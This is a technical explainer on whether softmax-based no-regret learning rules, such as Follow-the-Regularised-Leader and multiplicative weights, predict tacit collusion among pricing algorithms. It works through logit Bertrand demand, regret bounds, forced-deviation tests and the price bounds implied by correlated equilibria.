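# Do no-regret softmax choice rules predict tacit collusion among learning agents?

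## What are the learners, the market and the outcome called tacit collusion?

In tacit collusion, competing firms keep prices above the competitive level without making an agreement. Each firm avoids undercutting its rivals because it expects them to punish a price cut. Competition law mostly targets agreements, so firms that never make one may escape it. The problem gained attention once firms began using software that learns from experience to set prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, reported that simple learning programs in a simulated market settled on high prices, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate.

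A separate body of theory concerns learners that come with a mathematical guarantee, and many of them choose by a softmax (logit) rule. Such a rule gives every option a score and picks option i with probability

exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

where sᵢ is the score of option i and τ is the temperature. A high temperature makes the choice nearly uniform, and a low one makes the rule pick the top score almost every time. Suppose that the scores are accumulated past payoffs and that the temperature suits the length of play. The learner then does about as well, on average, as the best single option would have done in hindsight. Melo (2025), in *Learning in Random Utility Models Via Online Decision Problems*, shows that this rule is the same thing as Follow-the-Regularised-Leader, a standard algorithm in the theory of online learning.

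The same formula appears in agents that have no such guarantee. Q-learning, the method that Calvano and colleagues studied, estimates the long-run value of each price in each situation, and one variant draws its prices from a softmax of those estimates. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) uses soft actor-critic agents, which are rewarded in training for randomness as well as profit. A language model picks each piece of text from a softmax of its network's scores. None of these agents applies the softmax to a running total of what each price would have earned.

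It is therefore unclear whether the theory of the first kind of softmax helps predict how the second behaves. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, ran both kinds of learner on one pricing game. Multiplicative weights, a softmax rule over past payoffs, reached the competitive price, while Q-learning ended above it. But they also proved that other learners with the same guarantee as multiplicative weights can reach very high prices, so the guarantee alone cannot explain why multiplicative weights priced competitively.

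### The two pricing games

A stage game is one round of price setting. Each firm picks a price without seeing the other's, consumers buy, and each firm collects its profit. In the repeated game, the same firms play the stage game repeatedly, and a strategy is a rule for choosing the next price based on what has happened so far. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each firm, such that no firm can gain by changing only its own. The competitive benchmark is the Nash price of the stage game. The repeated game has many more equilibria, some with much higher prices, because a strategy can make a firm's next price depend on earlier prices.

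The older of the two games is Bertrand competition with identical goods, where the firm with the lowest price serves all demand and firms with equal prices split it. If cost is 0 and each consumer will pay up to 1, the monopoly price is 1, and two firms that both charge it each earn half of the total profit. If one firm cuts its price to 0.99, it serves everyone and nearly doubles its profit. Firms have the same incentive to undercut at every price clearly above cost, so the Nash price equals cost, or lies within a step or two of it when firms choose from a grid of prices.

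Most simulations use a gentler version, Bertrand competition with logit demand. The goods differ a little, and a lower price wins a larger share of consumers but never all of them. In Nisan and Zerah's notation the share of firm 1 is

q₁ = exp(μ(a − p₁)) / [exp(μ(a − p₁)) + exp(μ(a − p₂)) + exp(μa₀)]

Here a is the quality of the goods, a₀ is the value of buying nothing (the outside option) and μ is consumers' price sensitivity. Firm 1's profit is π₁ = (p₁ − c)q₁, where c is the cost per unit. The usual example sets a = 2, c = 1, a₀ = 0 and μ = 4. Calvano and colleagues, who made these values standard, use μ for the inverse of price sensitivity, so their papers list μ as 1/4.

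To find the Nash price, raise p₁ slightly. The firm gains q₁ on the units it still sells, and its share falls at the rate μq₁(1 − q₁). Setting the gain equal to the loss gives the first-order condition

(p − c)(1 − q) = 1/μ = 0.25

With equal prices, the solution is p ≈ 1.473. Each firm then serves 47% of consumers and earns 0.223. A monopolist that owned both products would reason differently, because some of the customers who leave one product move to the other and are not lost. Its condition is

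(p − c)(1 − 2q) = 0.25

where 1 − 2q is the fraction of consumers who buy nothing. The solution is p ≈ 1.925, with a profit of 0.3375 per product. The outside option does real work here. Without it, as Nisan and Zerah note, the Nash price would be c + 2/μ = 1.5 but the monopoly price would be infinite, since consumers would have nowhere to go.

Researchers place outcomes between these benchmarks with the profit index:

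(average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

It is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome. The formulas above give these values for the example:

| Prices of the two firms | Share of consumers | Profit | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1.473 (Nash) | 47% each | 0.223 each | 0 |
| Both 1.70 | 43% each | 0.304 each | 0.71 |
| Both 1.925 (monopoly) | 36% each | 0.3375 each | 1 |
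| 1.66 against 1.925 | 62% and 22% | 0.412 and 0.201 | 0.73 (average of the two) |

A price of 1.70 is halfway between the benchmarks, but its profit index is 0.71 because profit barely changes with price near the monopoly level. Some papers report a price index instead, which is not interchangeable with the profit index. The last row shows the most profitable undercut against a rival charging the monopoly price. It raises the undercutter's profit by 22%, whereas undercutting nearly doubles profit in the game with identical goods.

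Logit demand has the same mathematical form as a softmax rule, and *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) describes each firm's market share as a softmax of quality-adjusted prices. That softmax determines how many consumers buy from each firm at given prices, whether the seller is a person or a Q-learning program. A seller's softmax rule governs which price the seller posts, and its temperature is unrelated to μ. A seller can also use a softmax rule in the game with identical goods, where demand is not logit.

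### What regret measures

External regret compares what a learner earned with what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by everyone else. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines it per round. For a firm that charged pₜ in round t while its rival charged rₜ, over n rounds, it is

Regretₙ = (1/n) · [ maxₚ Σₜ π(p, rₜ) − Σₜ π(pₜ, rₜ) ]

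A learner is no-regret if this average goes to zero as n grows, whatever the rivals do. Melo uses the older name, Hannan consistency. No deterministic rule can achieve it. In Hartline's proof, an adversary foresees each choice and gives it a payoff of 0 while giving every other action 1. The learner earns nothing, while some fixed action would have earned at least half the maximum. These learners choose at random so that an adversary can't foresee their choices.

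In the logit example, suppose both firms charge the monopoly price of 1.925 in every round. Each earns 0.3375 per round, but would have earned 0.412 by always charging 1.66 while its rival charged 1.925. Each firm's regret therefore stays at about 0.074 per round, so firms that always charge the monopoly price are not no-regret learners.

That calculation holds the rival's price at 1.925, but a real rival might retaliate. If it plays a grim trigger strategy, charging the Nash price forever after the first undercut, the undercutter gains 0.074 once and then loses 0.115 in every later round. A patient firm facing such a rival is right to stay at 1.925, yet it still has an external regret of 0.074. Successful collusion at a steady price therefore produces regret, and a learner that drives its regret to zero has to give up such collusion.

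No-regret learning does not rule out high prices, because the argument against them covers only steady prices. When the two firms' prices move together from round to round, there may be no single price that would have earned either firm more than it actually earned. The resulting pattern is called a coarse correlated equilibrium, and its prices can be well above the Nash level.

### High prices without collusion

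A supra-competitive price is any price above the Nash price of the stage game, whatever its cause. Tacit collusion means that high prices persist because of the firms' strategies, which make undercutting unprofitable once rivals react. Calvano and colleagues take this definition from the economist Joseph Harrington, because otherwise a failure to optimise would count as collusion. They point to an earlier simulation by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak in which firms chose quantities. Programs that could not remember the past and did not value the future held back output even more than far-sighted ones did, although they had no means of punishing rivals.

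The profit index does not distinguish tacit collusion from high profits that arise without it. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) observes that two firms that always charge the monopoly price have an index of 1, although neither would respond to an undercut. The paper also calculates the index for random pricing. In the standard simulation, each firm chooses among fifteen prices between about 1.43 and 1.97, a range mostly above the Nash price. Two firms that pick uniformly at random from this grid earn 0.280 per round on average, which gives a profit index of 0.50. With a grid centred on the Nash price, they earn 0.172, an index of about −0.44. A softmax rule at a very high temperature is almost uniform, so softmax sellers could have an index near one half on the standard grid without having learned anything.

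Hartline instead calls high prices non-competitive, whether or not they count as collusive, because they are not an equilibrium of the stage game, even if they are one of the repeated game. He points out that an observer cannot distinguish a seller who commits to a high price so that others will follow from one who posts a high price out of ignorance. He therefore proposes that regulators test for competitive behaviour, which he defines using a stricter form of regret, rather than for intent.

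That may well be the better approach for a regulator, because consumers pay the same price either way. But we need the distinction to judge whether a theory of learning predicts tacit collusion. A theory could predict the right price level and still be wrong about what keeps prices there, and then it would also be wrong about what happens when a seller undercuts.

### The forced-deviation test

If the threat of punishment keeps firms from cutting prices, the punishment never happens, so it won't appear in a record of steady high prices. Calvano and colleagues therefore let two programs train until their behaviour settles, then force one to cut its price for a single round, usually to its best response, before it returns to its learned strategy. They count three things as signs of collusion: the rival cuts its price in the next round, both prices later return to their old level, and the program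 that was forced to cut ends up with less profit than if it had not.

*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, a 2023 paper, states that punishment deters a price cut if the one-round gain does not exceed the discounted profit lost afterwards. The discount factor, δ, is the weight of next round's profit relative to this round's. In the logit example, the best undercut from the monopoly price gains 0.074, and one round at the Nash price loses 0.115δ. With the usual δ of 0.95, the loss is 0.109, so a single round of punishment is enough. Under a grim trigger strategy, the threat deters the undercut for any δ above roughly 0.4.

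But a rival may cut its price out of ordinary self-interest rather than to punish. In the logit game, a firm's best price falls when its competitor's does. If the competitor moves from 1.925 to 1.66, the firm's best response falls from 1.66 to about 1.56, a drop 0.4 times the size of the competitor's. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, concludes that only costly punishment, a cut deeper than the rival's short-term interest would justify, is strong evidence of tacit collusion.

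Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, turn this objection into a measurement. They copy a running market, force the deviation only in the copy, and give both versions the same random draws, so any difference in the rival's price comes from the deviation, apart from some noise in how the models run. Their score is the rival's price cut divided by the deviator's. A firm that only best-responds scores about 0.29 to 0.44, depending on prices and the size of the cut, so a score has to be higher than that to count as punishment. A firm that holds the monopoly price and answers the best undercut with one round at the Nash price scores 1.72.

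A response above this baseline does not prove that the strategies form an equilibrium. Den Boer and colleagues construct a counterexample with only two prices, Nash and monopoly, and firms that remember one round. Both firms start at the monopoly price. When the experimenter makes firm 1 undercut, both firms charge the Nash price in the next round and return to the monopoly price after that, and firm 1 loses money if δ is above about 0.27. All three signs are present. But firm 1 keeps charging the monopoly price whenever firm 2 alone has undercut it, so firm 2 could undercut forever and earn 0.368 per round instead of 0.3375. Repeating the test with firm 2 as the deviator would help in this example, but with more prices there are many more deviations to try, including ones that last several rounds.

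In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran a broader check on 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs. They confirmed the original pattern, but also found that in 960 pairs the rival cut its price after a forced price *rise*. This counts against reading the cuts as punishment but does not refute it, since, as they acknowledge, a strategy may punish any departure from the expected price. The return to high prices is also weak evidence for that reading. In 914 pairs, every possible starting point led back to the same prices or the same cycle, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had argued that the recovery was not mechanical in this way, since both firms cut their prices further after a small forced cut before recovering.

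The profit results are more damaging because the best possible deviation, computed against the partner's frozen strategy, gained 17.5% on average, even though the standard one-round undercut lost money in 92% of the pairs. The partner's strategy usually made the price cut used in the test unprofitable but did not remove the incentive for better ones. A convincing test of tacit collusion therefore has to compare the rival's reaction with an ordinary best response and look for the most profitable deviation.

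A softmax rule over accumulated payoffs would probably show no punishment under any version of the test. After thousands of rounds, one more round of profits changes the totals very little relative to the temperature that the no-regret guarantee requires, so a single undercut hardly changes the rule's next prices. If two sellers using this rule keep prices above the Nash level, the cause must be something other than the threat of a price war.

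## Why is a softmax choice rule a form of Follow-the-Regularised-Leader?

The simplest way to learn from past payoffs is to add up what each option would have earned so far and choose the one with the highest total. Computer scientists call this rule Follow the Leader. Hartline describes it as the one-player version of fictitious play, an old model in game theory in which players expect their opponents to play each move as often as they have so far.

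*Consistency of vanishingly smooth fictitious play* (Faure and Benaïm, 2011) uses a standard example to show how badly this rule can fail. In matching pennies, a player earns 1 if her coin matches her opponent's and 0 if it does not. The opponent alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads. The player starts with totals of 1/3 for heads and 2/3 for tails, so she plays tails and loses. Heads now leads by 4/3 to 2/3, so she switches to heads just as her opponent moves to tails. She keeps losing every round, whereas always playing the same side would have won half of them, so her regret stays at 1/2 per round.

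She loses because a small change in the totals reverses her choice completely. Her choice probabilities would change gradually if the totals included random noise or if she faced a penalty for concentrated mixtures. Follow-the-Regularised-Leader (FTRL) uses the penalty. Melo shows that adding noise amounts to adding a penalty, and softmax is the case in which both have a simple formula.

### Adding noise to the totals

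The derivation starts from the random utility model, which economists use to describe choices among separate options, such as ways of travelling to work. The chooser gives each option a value, adds a random shock to it and picks the option with the highest sum. In Melo's version the value of option i is its accumulated payoff Uᵢ, so the learner picks the option with the highest

Uᵢ + τεᵢ

where εᵢ is the shock and τ sets its size. In 1957 the statistician James Hannan proved that a learner who does this with uniformly distributed shocks has no regret in the long run. Kalai and Vempala (2005), in *Efficient Algorithms for Online Decision Problems*, obtained a similar result with exponentially distributed shocks, and the method now goes by the name Follow the Perturbed Leader. In a game, the learner should draw new shocks every round. Hartline notes that a single draw at the start is enough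 only against a sequence of payoffs that does not depend on what the learner does.

The distribution of the shocks determines the choice probabilities. Suppose that the shocks are independent and follow the extreme-value (or Gumbel) distribution, under which a shock falls below x with probability exp(−e⁻ˣ). Option i wins if every other shock εⱼ is smaller than εᵢ + (Uᵢ − Uⱼ)/τ. To find the probability of that, fix εᵢ at x, multiply the probabilities for all the other options, and integrate over x:

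P(i wins) = ∫ e⁻ˣ exp(−A e⁻ˣ) dx, with A = Σⱼ exp((Uⱼ − Uᵢ)/τ)

Substituting z = e⁻ˣ turns this into the integral of exp(−Az) from zero to infinity, which is 1/A. Written out, 1/A is

exp(Uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Uⱼ/τ)

and this is the softmax rule. A seller who draws prices from a softmax over accumulated profits therefore chooses each price exactly as often as a seller who adds extreme-value noise to the totals and takes the highest.

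Some choice rules give each option a weight that depends only on that option's own payoff, then choose in proportion to the weights. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, proved that softmax is the only rule of this form that random shocks can generate. It is also the only one that a penalty on mixtures can generate.

### From the noise to a penalty

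To get from noise to a penalty, Melo looks at how high the winning sum is on average:

φ(U) = E[ maxᵢ (Uᵢ + τεᵢ) ]

Economists call φ the social surplus function. With extreme-value shocks, shifted so that their mean is zero, it equals

φ(U) = τ log Σᵢ exp(Uᵢ/τ)

where log is the natural logarithm. Now raise one total Uᵢ by a tiny amount. The highest sum rises by the same amount if option i is the winner and does not move otherwise. On average, then, φ rises by that amount times the probability that i wins. The slope of φ with respect to Uᵢ is therefore the probability of choosing option i, and the whole list of choice probabilities x is the gradient of φ. This holds for any well-behaved distribution of shocks. For extreme-value shocks, differentiating the formula for φ gives the softmax rule again.

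The penalty comes from a standard construction called the convex conjugate, which turns a function of the totals into a function of the slopes. Here the slopes are choice probabilities, so the conjugate is a function of the mixture:

R(x) = max over U of [ Σᵢ xᵢUᵢ − φ(U) ]

At the maximum, x must equal the gradient of φ, which for extreme-value shocks is the softmax of U. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives Uᵢ = τ log xᵢ + φ(U). Put this into the bracket, and φ(U) cancels because the probabilities sum to one:

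R(x) = τ Σᵢ xᵢ log xᵢ

This regulariser is the temperature τ times the negative of Shannon entropy, a common measure of how spread out a distribution is. It equals 0 when a mixture puts all probability on one option and falls to −τ log N for an even mixture of N options, so subtracting it penalises concentration.

Taking the conjugate of a convex function twice gives back the original function. Hence

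φ(U) = max over x of [ Σᵢ xᵢUᵢ − R(x) ]

and the mixture that attains the maximum is the gradient of φ, that is, the softmax mixture. But maximising accumulated payoff minus a penalty for concentration is exactly what FTRL does. A direct check takes one line. At the best mixture, moving a little probability from one option to another must not help, so Uᵢ − τ log xᵢ must be the same for every option, which makes xᵢ proportional to exp(Uᵢ/τ).

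Take three prices with accumulated profits of 100, 90 and 60, and a temperature of 20. The objective for three possible mixtures is as follows:

| Mixture | Expected total | Entropy term, −R(x) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the leader | 100.0 | 0 | 100.0 |
| One third each | 83.3 | 22.0 | 105.3 |
| Softmax (57%, 35%, 8%) | 93.4 | 17.7 | 111.1 |

The value of φ for these totals is also 111.1. Melo's interpretation of the entropy term explains why the numbers agree. A price with a low total is chosen only when its shock is large, so the chosen price's shock is above average. The entropy term is τ times the expected shock of the chosen price. For extreme-value noise, the expected shock of option i when it is chosen is −log xᵢ, which is about 0.6 for the leading price in the example and 2.6 for the price chosen 8% of the time. The entropy term that rewards spreading probability across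 prices in FTRL is therefore the average gain from noise in the random utility model.

Hofbauer and Sandholm had already proved that every random utility model with smooth choice probabilities corresponds to some penalty. They also found that the reverse is false, because with four or more options no distribution of shocks reproduces the choices that follow from the penalty −Σ log xᵢ. So FTRL is the wider class, and Melo's theorem that his algorithm is equivalent to FTRL applies only to penalties that come from random shocks, as the softmax penalty does.

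Abernethy, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Online Linear Optimization via Smoothing*, explain why noise and penalties have the same effect. The highest total, as a function of all the totals, has a kink wherever two options tie for the lead, and Follow the Leader jumps from one option to the other there. Noise and penalties both smooth the kink. Abernethy and colleagues credit the softmax case to the computer scientist Adam Kalai, but note that specialists in choice models seem to have known it for longer. Melo adds the economic interpretation and an extension to shocks that are correlated across options.

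### How much regret can remain?

Fudenberg and Levine (1995) showed in *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play* that a player who uses an exponential rule earns nearly as much as the best response to the opponent's historical frequencies would have earned, whatever the opponent does. Melo's proof quantifies the shortfall by tracking the value of φ from the first round to the last. Suppose that no payoff exceeds uₘₐₓ in absolute value and that the temperature is fixed for T rounds.

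Before the first round all totals are zero, and φ equals τ log N. After the last round, φ is at least as large as the highest total, because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is never below the largest exponent. The best fixed option's total is therefore at most τ log N plus the growth of φ over the run.

In each round the totals rise by that round's payoffs. If the slopes of φ stayed constant during the step, φ would grow by Σ xᵢuᵢ, which is precisely the learner's expected payoff, since the slopes are its choice probabilities. The slopes do change, but softmax limits how fast they can do so, and the resulting error is at most uₘₐₓ²/(2τ) per round. Adding up all rounds gives

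Total regret ≤ τ log N + T uₘₐₓ²/(2τ)

A higher temperature raises the first term and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at τ = uₘₐₓ √(T/(2 log N)), and then

Total regret ≤ uₘₐₓ √(2T log N)

Because this total grows with the square root of T, the average per round goes to zero. The proof does not depend on how rivals choose their prices.

For a seller with 15 prices, 10,000 rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, the best temperature is about 43. Total regret is then at most about 233, or 0.023 per round. The bound grows slowly with the number of prices, reaching 303 with 100 prices. The proof also allows for payoffs as low as −1, and a version restricted to payoffs between 0 and 1 would halve these figures. The figures are for expected payoffs, so random draws add some variation, which also averages out over time.

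In the logit pricing game of the previous section, no price on the standard grid earns more than about 0.43 in a round, which lowers the regret bound to 0.010 per round. Always charging the monopoly price gives a regret of 0.074 per round, far above that bound, so two well-tuned softmax sellers cannot both do so for 10,000 rounds. Their joint record of prices must be close to a coarse correlated equilibrium.

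With a fixed temperature, the seller can multiply the current probability of each price by exp(uᵢ/τ) each round and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one, without recomputing the whole formula. Computer scientists therefore also call the rule multiplicative weights, and Nisan and Zerah tested it under that name. At a temperature of 43, one round can change the odds between two prices by at most 2.4%, so a single undercut by a rival produces hardly any response.

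### Prices that resemble one another

Softmax assumes independent shocks, which is not always natural. A seller may regard 1.62 and 1.66 as nearly the same price, so a shock that favours one also favours the other. The nested logit model allows for this by sorting options into nests and letting shocks be correlated within each nest. Each nest k has a number λₖ between 0 and 1, and 1 − λₖ measures the correlation inside it. If every λₖ is 1, the model reduces to softmax.

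A nested-logit seller can be thought of as choosing in two stages. It picks a nest by softmax, using a score that summarises all the totals in the nest, and then picks a price inside the nest by softmax at the lower temperature λₖτ. The 2022 version of Melo's paper derives a penalty for this model that generalises Shannon entropy. It can be written as

R(x) = τ [ Σₖ Pₖ log Pₖ + Σₖ λₖPₖ Σᵢ wᵢ log wᵢ ]

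where Pₖ is the probability of nest k, and wᵢ is the probability of price i once the seller has chosen its nest. Concentrating on one price within a nest thus costs only λₖ times as much as the same concentration would under plain entropy. The seller hedges less between prices that it regards as similar.

Melo proves that the nested-logit seller also has no regret, with the bound

Total regret ≤ uₘₐₓ √(2T log N · (2/λ − 1))

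where λ is the smallest of the λₖ. The extra factor arises because the lower temperature inside a nest makes choices more sensitive to small differences in the totals. With λ = 0.5 it is √3, so the bound for 15 prices and 10,000 rounds rises from 233 to 403. With λ = 0.1 it is about 1,014, or 0.10 per round. These bounds are somewhat pessimistic, because they replace a quantity that depends on the nests with its maximum, log N. For three nests of five prices and λ = 0.5, Melo's more general theorem gives 338 instead of 403. A larger bound also does not show that a nested-logit seller would actually do worse.

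Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2024), in *Nested Replicator Dynamics, Nested Logit Choice, and Similarity-Based Learning*, reach the same rule by studying a large population whose members imitate more successful strategies and compare themselves most often with others who use similar ones. The population's mix of strategies evolves in the same way as the choice probabilities of a single learner who applies nested logit to accumulated payoffs. The paper shows that this learner is another case of FTRL. The no-regret property therefore does not depend on the exact softmax formula. Sellers in the same market can use different models from this family, and each keeps its own regret bound.

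### Why the temperature matters

The softmax formula alone guarantees nothing. For 15 prices, 10,000 rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound depends on the temperature as follows:

| Temperature on accumulated payoffs | τ log N | T/(2τ) | Bound per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 27 | 500 | 0.053 |
| 43 | 116 | 116 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 2,708 | 5 | 0.27 |

The temperature does not have to be exact. Hartline's recommended learning rate corresponds to a temperature of about 61, which gives a total bound of 248, only 6% above the minimum. But an error by a factor of twenty or more in either direction makes the bound at least ten times larger. Abernethy and colleagues describe the same trade-off for all rules of this kind. Too little smoothing lets an adversary exploit the learner's one-round delay in reacting, while too much keeps the learner from favouring the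 options that have done best.

At a fixed temperature of 1, the matching-pennies player still loses too often. In the example of Faure and Benaïm, her totals for the two sides of the coin differ by 1/3 before every odd round and by 2/3 before every even one, and the losing side always has the higher total. She wins 42% of the odd rounds and 34% of the even ones, so her regret settles at about 0.12 per round. At a temperature of 85, the best for two options and 10,000 rounds, the same gaps hardly affect her choice and her regret is about 0.0015 per round. Similarly, *On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations* (2014) shows that when learning takes place in continuous time with noisy payoffs, one term of the regret bound grows in proportion to time if the learning parameter stays constant.

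For regret per round to vanish, the temperature on accumulated payoffs has to grow with T, but more slowly than T. Faure and Benaïm proved that regret per round also vanishes when the temperature changes during play, provided it grows at least as fast as some positive power of the number of rounds t but more slowly than t.

The temperature usually grows with the square root of t, so the learner doesn't need to know in advance how long the game will last. A temperature of √(t/log N) in round t gives a bound of 2uₘₐₓ√(T log N), which is 329 instead of 233 in the pricing example.

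Papers on learning in games often apply the softmax to average payoffs instead of total payoffs, and call this smooth fictitious play. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) treats smooth fictitious play as another name for FTRL, but using averages changes the units of the temperature. After t rounds, a temperature of τ on averages has the same effect as a temperature of τt on totals, so a temperature that rises like √t on totals corresponds to one that falls like 1/√t on averages. The lectures in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recommend the same schedule, expressed as an inverse temperature on averages that rises like √t.

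A fixed temperature on average payoffs therefore amounts to a temperature on totals that grows in proportion to t, which is just too fast. The learner's regret per round does not vanish but has a long-run bound of

τ log N

For 15 prices and a temperature of 0.1, this is 0.27. Lowering the temperature can bring it arbitrarily close to zero, which is the sense in which Fudenberg and Levine's rule is nearly optimal. The loss also occurs outside worst-case proofs. Suppose one price earns 0.23 more than each of the other fourteen in every round. Even after the averages have made this clear, a softmax with a temperature of 0.1 still picks one of the inferior prices 58% of the time and loses 0.13 per round on average, however long it runs.

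### What a learner has to do to keep the guarantee

A pricing agent that draws its prices from a softmax inherits the guarantee if it meets four conditions.

1. **Its scores are the accumulated stage-game payoffs of all its actions.** The learner needs to know what each price would have earned in each round, including the prices it did not charge. A seller who sees only its own profit can estimate the missing payoffs, as the algorithm EXP3 does, but its bound is larger. Scores that include expected future profits, as in Q-learning, are a different quantity, and the proof does not apply to them. Some extra weight on recent rounds is harmless. Melo shows that a learner can add the average of the last few payoffs to its totals and still have no regret, as long as payoffs change by a limited amount from round to round. That result does not extend to a learner that gradually forgets old rounds.

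2. **Its temperature follows a suitable schedule.** On accumulated payoffs the temperature has to rise, and on average payoffs it has to fall, but more slowly than 1/t. If software cools a softmax over average payoffs at an exponential rate, the rule soon becomes Follow the Leader, with the weakness that the matching-pennies example exposes.

3. **It treats its rivals' moves as given.** The bound holds even against rivals who react to past prices, but external regret leaves those reactions out. Against the grim-trigger rival of the previous section, a softmax seller soon undercuts, and both firms end up at the Nash price. The seller's external regret is low, yet it earns 0.223 per round when it could have earned 0.3375 by never undercutting. Its policy regret, which takes the rival's reaction into account, stays high.

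4. **It keeps updating during play.** The proof adds up one step for every round, and each step relies on probabilities that reflect all earlier payoffs. Researchers often train a pricing program and then freeze its behaviour. A frozen program can lose money indefinitely if its rivals change theirs. If it has settled on the Nash price of 1.473 and its rival moves to 1.925, for example, it earns 0.368 per round, whereas a program that went on learning could find the price of 1.66 and earn 0.412.

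## How high can prices be when firms have no regret?

Firms that always charge the monopoly price have regret, but firms whose high prices rise and fall together may have none. A low fixed price would give up revenue in rounds when prices are high, and a high fixed price would lose customers in rounds when prices are low. The demand curve, the number of firms and the kind of regret the firms avoid determine how far above cost such prices can be.

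### Why no-regret play approaches an equilibrium

Imagine a mediator who draws a pair of prices from a known joint distribution and tells each firm its own price. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if no firm gains by ignoring the mediator and committing in advance to one fixed price. With p for a firm's own price and r for its rival's, the condition is

E[π(p, r)] ≥ E[π(p′, r)] for every fixed price p′

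The distribution is a correlated equilibrium (CE) if, in addition, no firm gains by changing its price after the mediator has named it. A firm might, for example, post 0.89 whenever the mediator says 0.90 and follow every other instruction. If φ stands for any such rule, the condition is

E[π(p, r)] ≥ E[π(φ(p), r)] for every rule φ

Committing to a fixed price is the special case in which φ replaces every price with the same one. Every CE is therefore a CCE, but many CCE are not CE.

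Learning firms have no mediator, but the record of their play can take its place. Pick one of the T rounds at random, each with probability 1/T, and let D be the resulting distribution of price pairs. If a firm had always charged p′ instead, its average gain under D would be

(1/T) Σₜ [π(p′, rₜ) − π(pₜ, rₜ)]

No firm can gain more than ε on average by switching to a fixed price, where ε is the largest total regret of any firm, divided by T. When every firm is a no-regret learner, ε goes to zero and the record approaches the set of CCE, though it need not settle on one of them. Melo proves the same result, but his Proposition 6 as printed omits the division by T. Under the guarantees for softmax rules, total regret can grow with √T, so the error would not shrink without the division.

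The same argument works for CE if each firm has low swap regret, which compares its profit with what the best rule φ would have earned:

Swap regret = (1/T) · [ max over φ of Σₜ π(φ(pₜ), rₜ) − Σₜ π(pₜ, rₜ) ]

A no-swap-regret learner drives this average to zero whatever its rivals do. If all firms do this, the empirical distribution of play approaches the set of CE.

### A high-price equilibrium worked by hand

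Take the game with identical goods, a cost of zero and customers who all buy at any price up to 1. The Nash price is then about zero. Now suppose that both firms always post the same random price x, with

Pr[x ≥ p] = B/p for every p between B and 1

Prices below B never occur, and x is exactly 1 with probability B.

A firm that commits to a fixed price p between B and 1 undercuts its rival whenever x is above p. It then serves everyone, so it earns p × B/p = B on average, whichever p it picks. A price below B wins every round but earns less than B. If the firm stays with the pattern, it earns half of the average price. That average is the area under the curve Pr[x ≥ p]:

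B + ∫ (B/p) dp = B(1 + ln(1/B)), with the integral running from B to 1

Staying is at least as good as any fixed price if B(1 + ln(1/B))/2 ≥ B, which requires ln(1/B) ≥ 1. The largest B that satisfies this is 1/e, about 0.368. At that value the average price is 2/e, about 0.74, and each firm earns 0.368. Two firms that split the monopoly profit would earn 0.5 each, so the profit index is also 0.74.

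| Fixed price | Share of rounds in which it undercuts the rival | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100% | 0.300 |
| 0.40 | 92% | 0.368 |
| 0.60 | 61% | 0.368 |
| 0.80 | 46% | 0.368 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.368 |
| Follow the pattern | never (always a tie) | 0.368 |

Neither firm punishes anyone in this equilibrium. It holds because a fixed price is a blunt way of undercutting a price that keeps moving.

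Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, found this distribution in a first-price auction for an item worth 1 to both bidders. A bidder who wins with a bid of b earns 1 − b, the same as a seller who wins with a price of 1 − b. The paper proves that the lowest average revenue in any CCE of this auction is 1 − 2/e, so the highest average price that no-regret duopolists can sustain in this game is 2/e, or about 0.74.

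The proof extends to n firms. Let m be the average of the lowest posted price. The firms' profits add up to m, so at least one firm earns U ≤ m/n. That firm could have committed to any price p, so p × Pr[lowest price > p] cannot exceed U. The chance that the lowest price exceeds p is then at most U/p, and the calculation above gives m ≤ U(1 + ln(1/U)). Since m is at least nU, ln(1/U) must be at least n − 1. The average price is therefore at most

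n/eⁿ⁻¹

which is 0.41 for three firms, 0.20 for four and 0.09 for five. Feldman and colleagues show that this bound is tight. No-regret learning leaves a lot of room for high prices in a duopoly but very little once there are five or six sellers of the same good.

### Firms with no swap regret

The worked example depends on firms not using their own prices to infer their rival's. Whenever a firm is about to post 0.90, its rival is posting 0.90 too, so a price one small step lower would win all the customers. Undercutting in this way at every price would earn the firm almost 0.74 per round instead of 0.37, so its swap regret is about 0.37 even though its external regret is zero.

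No high-price pattern in this market survives that kind of deviation. Suppose p is the highest price either firm ever posts, and it is at least three grid steps above cost. A firm posting p sells only when its rival also posts p, and then it gets half of the customers. By posting one step lower, it would get all of them in those rounds and earn more. If the rival never matches p, the firm sells nothing at p and would do better at a low price. Either way the firm gains by not posting p, so p cannot be part of a CE.

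*Correlated equilibria in homogeneous good Bertrand competition* (Jann and Schottmüller, 2015) proves that with continuous prices and equal costs, the only correlated equilibrium (CE) is the Nash equilibrium. If costs differ, the market price cannot exceed the second-lowest cost. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to price grids. With k price steps between 0 and 1 and total demand of at most 1, each of two firms with equal costs earns at most 1/k in any CE. If prices are in cents and the highest price is a dollar, each firm earns at most one cent per round.

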